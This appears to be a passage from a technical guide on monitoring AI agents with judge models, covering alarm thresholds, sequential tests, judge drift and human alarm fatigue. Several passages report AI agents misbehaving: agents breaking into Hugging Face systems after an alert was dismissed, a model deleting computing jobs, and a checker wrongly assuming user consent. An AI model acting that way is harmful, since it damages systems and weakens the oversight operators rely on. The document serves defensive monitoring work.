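A high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor will work for the retailer, because it averages over all thresholds and the retailer can use only the strictest ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a method for monitoring unfinished runs. PrefixGuard's results on four agent benchmarks showed that a monitor can rank runs well and still not give usable first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

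A second review stage can close much of the gap. In Claude Code's two-stage check, the second stage removed about 95% of the wrongful blocks and kept about 89% of the correct ones. If a second judge did the same for the retailer, it would cut the 1,000 false flags to 47 and keep 8 of the 9 true ones. That would leave 55 flags a day, slightly more than one reviewer can read, and about one in seven would be correct. This estimate is rough because the Claude Code figures describe single actions and include only 52 dangerous ones.

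Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its check missed, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second judge that reasons at length can make the same mistake and dismiss a correct flag.

The budget also depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. After a wrongful block in Claude Code, the agent usually has to retry only once, so users can tolerate a rate of 0.4% over thousands of actions. If every wrongful block ended the session or woke an engineer, the same rate would be far too high.

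Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents shows how much filtering a small review team needs. Anthropic reported in an April 2026 alignment risk update that its monitors flagged about 1% of internal traffic. For the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs, a second stage removed 95% of the flags, and further summarising left about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. This monitor also flagged two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focused on the kinds of misconduct that Anthropic considered riskiest.

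### Error budgets and burn rates

Reviewing flags one by one can find individual bad runs. To detect a decline in the average, an operator needs a rule for when a failure rate is high enough to interrupt somebody. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its workbook for service engineers, sets out such a rule in detail.

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of events that succeed over some period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. The error budget is the share that may fail, here 0.1%, unlike a false-alarm budget, which limits mistaken alerts. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the budgeted one. At a burn rate of 1, the error budget lasts 30 days. At 10 it lasts three days, and in a total outage, when the burn rate is 1,000, it lasts 43 minutes.

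Google judges an alert rule by its precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision and recall are counted over significant events, meaning those that use up a large part of the error budget. Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive, and reset time is how long it keeps firing after engineers have fixed the problem.

Simple rules do badly on at least one of these. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Averaging over 36 hours improves precision and still catches a total outage in about two minutes, but the alert then keeps firing for 36 hours. If the rule instead requires the failure rate to stay high for an hour, a total outage uses 140% of the month's budget before the alert fires.

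Google's preferred rule combines several windows. For each one, it picks a share of the monthly budget that is worth an alert and converts it to a burn rate:

burn rate = share of budget × length of the period / length of the window.

Using 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 hours / 1 hour = 14.4. Each long window is paired with a short one, usually a twelfth as long, and the alert fires only while the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both. The long window shows that the failures have used a meaningful part of the budget, and the short one shows that they are still happening. With a one-hour window and a five-minute window, the alert stops about five minutes after the failures do.

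The table lists Google's recommended settings and the failure rates they imply under two objectives. A page alerts an engineer immediately, and a ticket can wait until the next working day.

| Alert | Long and short windows | Burn rate | Failure rate, 99.9% objective | Failure rate, 95% objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 72% |
| Page | 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 30% |
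| Ticket | 24 hours, 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Ticket | 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |

### Do burn rates work for agents?

Agents rarely work well enough to meet a 99.9% objective, and the last column shows the effect of a looser one. With a 95% objective, the usual one-hour page would fire only if 72% of runs were failing. With a 90% objective, it would require a failure rate of 144%, so, as Google notes, it could never fire.

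Smaller declines would go unnoticed for days. Suppose the airline's agent normally fails 3% of its runs and the objective is 95%. If a new model doubles the failure rate to 6%, neither page will fire. A ticket will open only when the three-day average passes 5%, which will take two days.

The airline therefore has to choose its own thresholds to suit the number of runs it scores. Suppose it pages an engineer when more than 10% of an hour's scored runs fail. If it scores only 5% of its traffic, it gets about 21 scores an hour, and three failures are enough to trigger the page. At the normal 3% failure rate, that happens by chance in about 2.4% of hours, or four times a week. If the airline instead averages over six hours, it has 125 scores, and it would take 13 failures to trigger the page, which would almost never happen by chance. But if the failure rate jumped to 20%, the six-hour average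 would take about two and a half hours to pass 10%, compared with about 25 minutes for the one-hour average.

Google describes the same difficulty in services with little traffic. If a service with a 99.9% objective gets ten requests an hour, one failure uses about 14% of its monthly error budget. Sampling can put even a busy agent in this position. Google's remedies include a longer window, a looser objective, artificial requests, and combining several small services into one for monitoring. But artificial requests that keep succeeding can hide failures that affect only real customers, and combining services can hide the complete failure of one of them.

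The judge's false positives also use up the error budget. Under a 99.9% objective, a judge with a 2% false-positive rate would produce a burn rate of about 20 even if the agent never failed, so the alert would page constantly. The airline has to leave room for false flags in the objective or correct the failure rate for them before calculating the burn rate.

Error budgets are least suitable for serious misbehavior because they treat all failures as equal. At 300,000 runs a month, a 95% objective allows 15,000 failures, and an agent that copied the customer database would count as one of them. Google says it may make sense to investigate every failure when a single request is valuable enough, but that the alert then comes too late. The airline should keep severe misconduct out of the error budget and have someone review every flag for it. It should also check such actions before they run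 where it can.

The four criteria and the paired windows are still useful for agents, but the numbers in Google's table are useful only if the operator's objective is close to Google's.

### What repeated testing does to the budget

An alert rule that is accurate on one check can still fire far too often when software repeats the check all day. Suppose the airline tracks five rubric lines for 40 kinds of request, which makes 200 series of scores. It tests each series every five minutes, or 288 times a day, for a total of 57,600 daily tests. At the 0.1% level, a healthy series raises an alarm in one test out of 1,000, so the airline gets about 58 false alarms a day.

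Consecutive tests share most of their data, so these alarms come in clusters, and software can merge each cluster into one incident. But the average is still 58 alarms a day. To reduce it to one, the airline would have to run each test at a significance level of about 0.0017%, which would make real declines much harder to detect. Repeatedly testing a single series also produces false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

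The problem also arises within a run if a judge scores every step and flags the run when any score is bad enough. If 0.1% of good steps get such a score and the errors are independent, the judge will flag 7.7% of good 80-step runs.

*E-valuator* (2025) gives a method for controlling the false-alarm rate for runs of any length. The operator takes a set of runs known to be good, records the most suspicious score in each, and chooses a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed. Because the threshold comes from a limited set of runs, the method keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level α with probability at least 1 − δ, not with certainty. The overall chance of a false alarm on a new good run is therefore at most α + δ. An operator who wants that chance to be at most 1% could set both α and δ to 0.5%.

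### CUSUM and average run length

Statisticians have methods designed for continuously checking scores that arrive one after another. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should use these methods on deployed models. An operator would define a score for each interaction, estimate its normal behavior, and raise an alarm once the evidence of a lasting change passes a threshold.

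The classic method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Suppose the airline's agent normally fails 5% of its runs, and the airline wants to know quickly if that rises to 10%. The airline keeps a running total, starting at zero. It adds 1 for every failure and subtracts 0.078 for every pass, but never lets the total go below zero.

These weights depend on how likely each result is at the two failure rates. A failure is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, while a pass is only slightly less likely (0.90 against 0.95). CUSUM uses the logarithms of those ratios, and dividing them by ln 2 makes a failure worth exactly 1 point. While the agent is healthy, the total tends to fall by about 0.024 per run and stays near zero. At a 10% failure rate, it tends to rise by about 0.030 per run.

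The usual measure of false alarms for CUSUM is the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. "Run" here means a stretch of observations, not an agent's run. With these weights and an alarm at *h* points, the average run length is at least 2 to the power *h*.

If the airline scores 500 runs a day and accepts one false alarm a month, it needs an average run length of 15,000. Setting the alarm threshold at 13.9 points guarantees this. If the failure rate then rose to 10%, CUSUM would detect it after about 470 scored runs, or roughly a day. If runs are independent and exactly 5% fail, the actual average run length at this threshold is dozens of times longer than 15,000, so the airline could replay old scores to find a lower threshold that still meets its budget.

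False alarms come at nearly random times, so a monitor that averages one a month has about a 63% chance of raising at least one in any given month.

CUSUM is also easy to run on many series at once. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that it needs a constant amount of memory and computation. The software has to store only the current total, however many scores it has read.

### An e-process worked by hand

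An e-process instead guarantees a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The airline starts with a value of 1. Using the same two failure rates, it multiplies the value by 0.10/0.05 = 2 for each failure and by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 for each pass. It raises an alarm if the value reaches 100.

One failure takes the value to 2. Nine passes bring it down to 1.23, and a second failure raises it to 2.46. Seven failures in a row from the start would take it to 128 and set off the alarm. The table shows the value after 220 scored runs.

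| Failures in 220 runs | Failure rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5% | 0.025 |
| 16 | 7.3% | 1.06 |
| 22 | 10% | 94 |
| 23 | 10.5% | 199 |

The false-alarm guarantee holds because the multiplier averages 1 when the agent is healthy. Five percent of runs double the value and 95% multiply it by 0.947, which gives 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. The value therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair bets and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, that gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, whatever the strategy and however long the game. So the airline can check the value after every run, for as long as it likes, with at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm. In general, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, an alarm at 1/α limits that chance to α. The paper adds that a threshold calibrated on past data can detect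 more, but its guarantee is weaker.

At a 10% failure rate, the logarithm of the value grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0206 per run. The alarm fires when the logarithm reaches ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 220 runs, or 11 hours at 500 scored runs a day.

That figure assumes that the failure rate rises just as the e-process starts. While the agent is healthy, the e-process's value shrinks, typically to around one eighteen-millionth after 1,000 runs. If the failure rate then rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 1,030 runs instead of 220. This kind of e-process is therefore best for checking changes with a known start date, such as whether a newly released model is worse than the old one. An airline that starts a new e-process with every weekly release should expect at most about one false alarm every two years.

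For monitoring without a starting date, the airline can keep the e-process from falling below 1, which turns it into the CUSUM above, with each point standing for one doubling. This replaces the lifetime limit with a guaranteed average run length. The threshold then has to be much higher, because an alarm at 100 would guarantee an average of only 100 runs before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the approach to many kinds of data for which the operator can't specify an exact distribution, and its guarantee on the average run length doesn't require independent observations. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these were the first methods with a provable guarantee for many such problems.

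An e-process tuned to a 10% failure rate can miss a smaller decline, because its value tends to shrink when fewer than about 7.2% of runs fail. The airline can instead run several e-processes, tuned to 7%, 10% and 20% for example, and use their average. The average of several fair games is still fair, so the 1% limit holds.

The airline can also keep the 1% limit across all 200 series by multiplying the threshold by 200. Li uses this correction to monitor every combination of rubric and type of traffic. With an alarm at 20,000, detection takes about 480 runs instead of 220. Splitting up the data delays detection even more. If the airline scores 500 runs a day across 40 equally common kinds of request, each series gets 12 or 13 scores a day, so 480 runs take more than five weeks. Scoring all 10,000 runs would reduce this to two days.

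### When live traffic breaks the guarantee

The 1% limit holds only if a healthy agent's chance of failing each run, given everything that came before, is at most 5%. If an airline estimated the normal rate from 400 runs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 6%. In that case, the chance of eventually getting an alarm could be as high as 9%. If the true rate were above 7.2%, an alarm would eventually be certain, even though the agent had not changed.

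Li estimates the normal average score from past data and then tests whether scores have fallen more than 0.05 below it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This margin helps limit false alarms, but the monitor isn't designed to detect smaller declines.

The normal rate can also vary from hour to hour. If a storm grounds flights, the agent may get several hundred difficult rebookings in an afternoon and fail 15% of them. The average over the year might still be 5%, but the e-process would raise an alarm within a couple of hundred runs. Dependence between runs is not a problem by itself, as long as the chance of failure on the next run stays at or below 5%. The airline could use a higher normal rate on days with many cancellations, provided it sets that rate before it sees the scores.

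Xie notes that live traffic also shifts when users adapt to earlier answers, when the documents a model looks up change, and when operators update the model. For such data, Xie suggests it is better to test whether the way the next score depends on the past has changed. After an alarm, the operator may have to re-estimate the normal rate before trusting further alarms. A change in the judge can set off the same alarm as a change in the agent.

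The alarm threshold doesn't translate exactly into a false-alarm rate in live use. An operator can estimate that rate more realistically by running the rule on several months of old scores and counting the alarms that had no real cause.

### The people who answer the alarms

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for years. It occurs when staff get so many alarms that they become desensitised and respond late or not at all. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites figures of about 820 alarms a day for each patient in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which need no clinical action.

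In intensive care, estimates of the share of good alarms vary with the definition of "good". *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a problem with a machine. An alarm can be accurate and still need no action, so the operator of a judge model should count how many flags needed action as well as how many were correct.

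Training may help only a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses silenced, ignored, delayed or switched off 61% of alarms without investigating before a manual on handling alarms was introduced, and 53% afterward.

Anthropic's test with paid testers is closer to the work of reviewing agents. The testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The share that the automated check blocked stayed about the same throughout.

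In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the tasks and scoring rules it trains its models on. It found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and each flagged environment needed a human decision. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags the reviewers wrongly dismissed or whether their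 workload was the reason. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with live runs. At the retailer in the first example, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 flags without reading them would be right more than 99% of the time. If the retailer calculates precision from its reviewers' verdicts, wrong dismissals will make the judge look worse than it is, and engineers may raise its threshold and miss more bad runs. The retailer could guard against wrong dismissals by giving a second reviewer a random sample of dismissed flags. It could also put a few runs it knows to be bad in the queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

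OpenAI has changed what happens when reviewers are unsure about an alert. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about two weeks after on-call staff had investigated a security alert and let the agents' evaluation continue. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it now aims for its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

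Under this rule, a team pauses its work when it is uncertain. That makes sense when a pause does much less harm than it might prevent. If one severe alert in ten is correct, pausing is worthwhile on average when the harm it prevents after a correct alert is more than nine times the harm a needless pause does. The rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare, because a team that had to pause several times a day would be under pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe.

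Even if everyone meets these targets, up to an hour can pass between the monitor's first flag and the pause. The accounting agent that Mandiant investigated ran up about $50,000 in charges in less than an hour. An operator whose agents can do expensive damage within minutes also needs spending limits and checks that work without waiting for a person.

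## When the judge changes

A change in the judge can also cause an alarm, so a team that pauses its agents after one may be pausing agents that haven't changed. In the earlier example, the airline's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags about 3% of runs when 1.3% are bad. If its specificity slips to 0.97 while the agents stay the same, it flags 0.80 × 0.013 + 0.03 × 0.987, or about 4%. With 10,000 runs a day, that adds about 100 flags a day.

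Correcting the flag rate with the judge's old error rates would double the estimated rate of bad runs, from 1.3% to 2.6%. A change in the judge can also hide a real increase in bad runs. If bad runs actually doubled to 2.6% in the same week that the judge's specificity rose to 0.99, the flag rate would stay at about 3%.

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to human judgement. It has three causes. Someone may change the judge model or its prompt, the traffic may move toward cases the judge handles worse, or people may change their minds about what counts as a bad run.

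### How each cause works

Operators change the judge when they adopt a newer model or reword the rubric. A company that hosts the model can also change it without telling them.

A change in traffic can change a judge's error rates, because they are averages over the cases it scores. Suppose the airline's judge has a specificity of 0.935 on rebookings after a cancelled flight and 0.985 on everything else. When rebookings make up 10% of runs, its overall specificity is 0.98. In a stormy month they might make up 30%, which would lower the overall specificity to 0.97. If nothing else differs between the two kinds of request, the flag rate again rises from 3% to 4%, even though the agent and the judge are unchanged.

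Upgrading the agent changes the traffic too. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult maths problems, every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers, and retraining on those answers helped. These judges were specially trained to choose between two answers, so a general model with a rubric may lose less accuracy. But if its accuracy also drops, the scores become less reliable just when the airline wants to know whether its new agent is better.

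People's standards can change while the judge and the traffic stay the same. The airline might at first accept an agent writing "your refund is on its way" shortly before it calls the refund tool. After complaints, the airline might require agents to wait until the call succeeds. The judge would still accept the early message, which would now be wrong. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) uses the term "criteria drift", from earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, for the way people discover and revise their criteria as they read a model's outputs.

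The evidence that people are inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that their standards move in one direction. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 10-point scale, which could be chance. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Between the two rounds, the team also tuned an AI system to pick ideas that matched the first ratings. Its apparent improvement disappeared after the team corrected for how people had re-rated the repeated idea.

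### New versions of a judge

A newer judge isn't reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but on a wider pool the difference was smaller and could have been zero.

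Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so the problem was in converting its assessment into a number. The repeated score would have looked like a modest shift toward leniency on a chart of averages.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each type of change. If scores shift but proposals stay in roughly the same order, the operator can recalibrate. If the order changes, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to rescore old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. If nearly everything gets the same score, the operator shouldn't use the new judge. To find out which case applies, they suggest making about 200 judge calls on a small test set before any switch.

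The same distinction matters for an airline whose judge gives yes-or-no answers. Two judges could each flag 300 runs a day but have only 200 in common. Replacing one with the other would leave the flag rate unchanged, but 100 of the 300 runs flagged for reviewers each day would be different.

A small test set can reveal a change of judge but give a poor estimate of its effect. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges put 12.5% of the 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the wider pool. Recalibrating with the test proposals reduced disagreement in the wider pool to 19%.

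Other studies found uneven progress between versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant documents are to a search. With one prompt, the share of exactly correct labels fell from 48% for Qwen2.5-7B to 15% for Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56% for Qwen3.5-9B. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable improvement in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax models. None of these studies used agent runs, so the airline can't use them to predict how much a given upgrade would change its scores, but they are a good reason for it to test each upgrade on its own runs.

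### Li's test for a changed judge

Li designed a monitor to tell whether the system under review or the judge caused an alarm. In its main part, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger judge scores a random sample. Prediction-powered estimation combines the two sets of scores, and an e-process accumulates evidence that the average score has fallen for some combination of rubric and topic. This part treats the stronger judge as correct, so if that judge became stricter, it could set off the same alarm as worse answers.

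The other part uses an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labeled items that Li sets aside before monitoring starts. After every fifth live item, the software draws one of 200 anchors at random and has the current strong judge score it. A second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, and raises an alarm if the gap moves in either direction. The system cannot affect the anchors, so apart from false alarms, only a change in the judge can trigger this alarm.

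A rule then turns the two alarms into a verdict. After the main monitor raises an alarm, the rule allows a set number of items, called the guard window, for the anchor monitor to raise one too.

| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change |
| Alarm or no alarm | Alarm before the main one, or within the guard window after it | The judge changed |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the guard window | The system changed |

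If both changed, the rule is meant to treat the judge as the cause, because the main monitor's alarm can't be trusted until someone has checked the judge. A real decline that coincides with a judge change may therefore go unrecognised for a while.

Li tested the design on two datasets, each with 1,498 items that people had already rated. One contains chatbot answers, scored on five rubrics, and the other contains summaries of Reddit posts, scored on four. For most conditions, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. Each monitor had a false-alarm limit of 10%.

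The most realistic test replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Li calls this a silent version bump, but it is also a switch to a smaller model. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor identified the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers, after a median of about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after a median of about 555. With only 50 anchors, scored after every twentieth item, it identified the change in just 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

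In this test, the monitor never attributed the judge's change to the system, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. Li therefore also tested the same judge model with a stricter prompt, which included an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 for chatbot answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for summaries, generally a larger change than switching models had caused. An operator should therefore test a reworded prompt as carefully as a new model.

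The stricter prompt caused some wrong verdicts. Li ran 120 streams per dataset, and in half of them the answers or summaries had also got worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule attributed the change to the system alone in 29 streams of chatbot answers and 5 of summaries. Lengthening the window to 300 items reduced these counts to 10 and 0. The longer window delays the verdict that the system changed, but not the alarms.

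Having too few anchors is especially harmful when the judge becomes stricter. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and again used 50 anchors at one in 20. The main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchor monitor, and the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries. With 200 anchors at one in five, it did so in 0 and 5 streams, respectively. An operator with too few anchors gets a definite answer that is usually wrong, while an operator without anchors at least knows that the alarm is ambiguous.

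Li also ran other detectors on the same anchor scores. The rolling test, a z-test repeated after every score, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of those of summaries. The e-process did so on 3% of each. Page–Hinkley, a classical method calibrated on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it caught the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of chatbot streams and 40% of summary streams.

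### What Li's monitor costs and misses

The full monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. Of those 64 percentage points, the cheap judge accounted for 12.5, the strong judge's live sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A cheaper version cost 21% of the same baseline but missed most real declines in the system. These figures cover only judge calls, since the human labels came with the datasets. At five minutes per run, labelling 200 anchors would take the airline about 17 hours.

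The airline's anchors would cost much less relative to its traffic. The monitor needed only about 100 anchor scores to detect the model change, however many live items came between them. At the earlier price of about 1.4 cents a run, the airline could re-score all 200 anchors every night for less than $3.

Li also found that pooling scores across topics can hide a decline. When quality fell slightly on one rubric for one topic, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected the drop, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it in about half of the streams at 20% and nearly three-quarters at 30%. The anchor monitor also pools the topics, so the anchors might not show that a new judge was stricter if it was stricter only on the airline's Portuguese runs.

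The main limitation is that all the data were single answers and summaries, not agent runs. A judge of agents has to read far more text and may have to find one missing tool call. The airline's scores are also yes-or-no flags for something rare, which makes small changes harder to detect than in a graded average. If the new judge wrongly flags the same good runs as the old one plus another 1%, it will add only about two flags across 200 good anchors. The airline would need about 800 good anchors to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, even if the judge always gave the same answer to the same run.

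The airline can detect such a change without human labels. Li's monitor measures how much the judge's gap from the labels has changed, but the labels stay the same, so they cancel out on average. The airline could instead have the judge re-score 2,000 stored runs for $27. If the judge's specificity had slipped from 0.98 to 0.97, it would flag about 80 runs instead of 60. The airline would still need labels to find out whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

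### Why anchors don't show that traffic has moved

Because anchors are separate from live traffic, they can't reveal a drop in the judge's accuracy caused by a change in what customers ask for. An unchanged judge gives the anchors the same scores whatever the live requests are. In the storm example, the judge's specificity would still be 0.98 on an anchor set with 10% rebookings, even though it had fallen to 0.97 on live runs. If the extra flags set off the main monitor, anyone applying Li's rule would wrongly conclude that the agent had got worse. Adding more anchors from before the storm would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

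The airline can partly fix this by recording each anchor's type of request and weighting the results to match current traffic. With 30% rebookings, the weighted specificity would correctly be 0.97. But if the airline started selling hotel rooms, its anchor set would contain no hotel bookings to weight, so the airline would have to label some new runs.

Fixed labels also go out of date when standards change. If the airline bans "your refund is on its way", the judge and the old labels can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically by relabelling them under the current standard. If the airline also replaces some of them with recent runs, it should do so gradually so that it can compare the judge on the remaining items before and after each refresh.

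### Drift without a new judge

Tuning a judge to recent traffic can make it worse when the traffic changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, simulated this with online-shopping chatbot conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge model stayed the same throughout each stream of 500 items, but the researchers' software re-tuned its prompt at six scheduled points, using the human ratings of items already seen. After item 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated conversations.

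Just after the shift, the re-tuned prompts lost some of their advantage over the original prompt in all 12 set-ups, and some runs did worse than the original. In one type of stream, one set-up went from 59% less error than the original prompt to 11% more, then ended with 39% less. All 12 set-ups finished ahead of the original prompt, but most did not fully regain their earlier lead. Kleinkop and colleagues think the prompts may have become too specialised to the earlier conversations, but they didn't test this.

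Re-tuning the judge as soon as recent errors got too large worked better than re-tuning on a schedule. In the two set-ups that Kleinkop and colleagues tried, the most responsive trigger reduced the average error from 0.53 to 0.47 and from 0.59 to 0.49 on a five-point scale. However, the experiment assumed that a human rating arrived immediately after every item, and an airline with a human rating for every run would have little need for a judge. Re-tuning also changes the judge, which used up to seven different prompts on a single stream of 500 items, so a chart of average scores would mix changes in the conversations with changes in the prompt.

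A more practical way to detect drift is to have people regularly label a small sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for judges that vet short messages explaining why it recommends a title. During tests, Netflix generated hundreds of thousands of messages a week, and people relabelled about 300 of them. The sample included messages that the judges had passed immediately, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer titles.

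At least three people rate each message, and Netflix treats the majority's answer as correct. It raises an alert if a judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. It also runs this test separately on new titles, where changes in traffic are likely to appear first.

During a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the judges stayed within the limit on every measure, including on new titles, so the alert never triggered re-tuning. This is some evidence that a judge can stay accurate for five weeks, but it doesn't show that the check would catch a judge that became inaccurate. The limit can also be loose. If three raters agreed with the majority 95%, 90% and 82% of the time, their average would be 89% and the limit about 76%, so a judge could fall from 89% to 77% without triggering an alert.

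Reading the messages revealed problems that the agreement measures might have missed. Some messages compared stand-up specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the labelling guidelines and re-tune the judges to match. This keeps the judges up to date with people's standards, but scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable.

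For the airline, a weekly sample of 300 random runs would include only about four bad ones. If it instead sampled 150 flagged and 150 unflagged runs, it would expect about 52 bad runs among the flagged ones and less than one among the unflagged ones. From these fresh labels, it would learn a lot about false flags but almost nothing about the bad runs its judge misses. To measure those misses, it would still have to plant runs it knows are bad.

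### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Planned updates to the judge model | Hidden changes by the host, new traffic, new standards |
| Old and new judges on the same runs | How a planned switch changes the scores | Errors that both judges make, later drift |
| Anchor set | Changes in the judge, including hidden ones | New traffic, new standards, changes confined to a small class of runs |
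| Fresh human labels | Growing disagreement with people, whatever the cause | Rare missed runs, and which cause is responsible |
| Several judges | One judge moving away from the others | Errors that the judges share |

Keeping the same model version is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 hosted models by sending each one the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of the reply. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes that the hosts had not disclosed. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. None affected the 19 models that OpenAI hosted itself, but OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to change once on Azure, Microsoft's hosting service. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software,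 and it doesn't show whether a change would affect a judge's verdicts.

Even a model version documented as fixed can behave differently over time. Anthropic says that it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used one such ID from the Claude 4.6 generation and found that the model later began refusing two questions it had previously answered. One measure of bias also halved, while a related one stayed the same. An operator can reduce this risk by running an open-weight judge on its own computers, but still has to control software updates.

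Running the old and new judges side by side is the best preparation for a planned switch. For about $135 extra, the airline could score a full day's runs with both. If the old judge flagged 300 runs and the new one 400, the difference would come from the judges, because the runs were identical. Suppose the new judge alone flagged 120 runs and the old judge alone flagged 20. Staff could read all 140 disagreements in about 12 hours and see which judge was usually right. The airline should also run the old judge twice on some of the runs, since even an unchanged judge doesn't always give the same answer.

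Using several judges improves accuracy less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. All nine gave the same wrong answer, or different wrong answers, on 51 of them. When the average correlation between the errors of *k* judges is *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

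*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove their shared errors.

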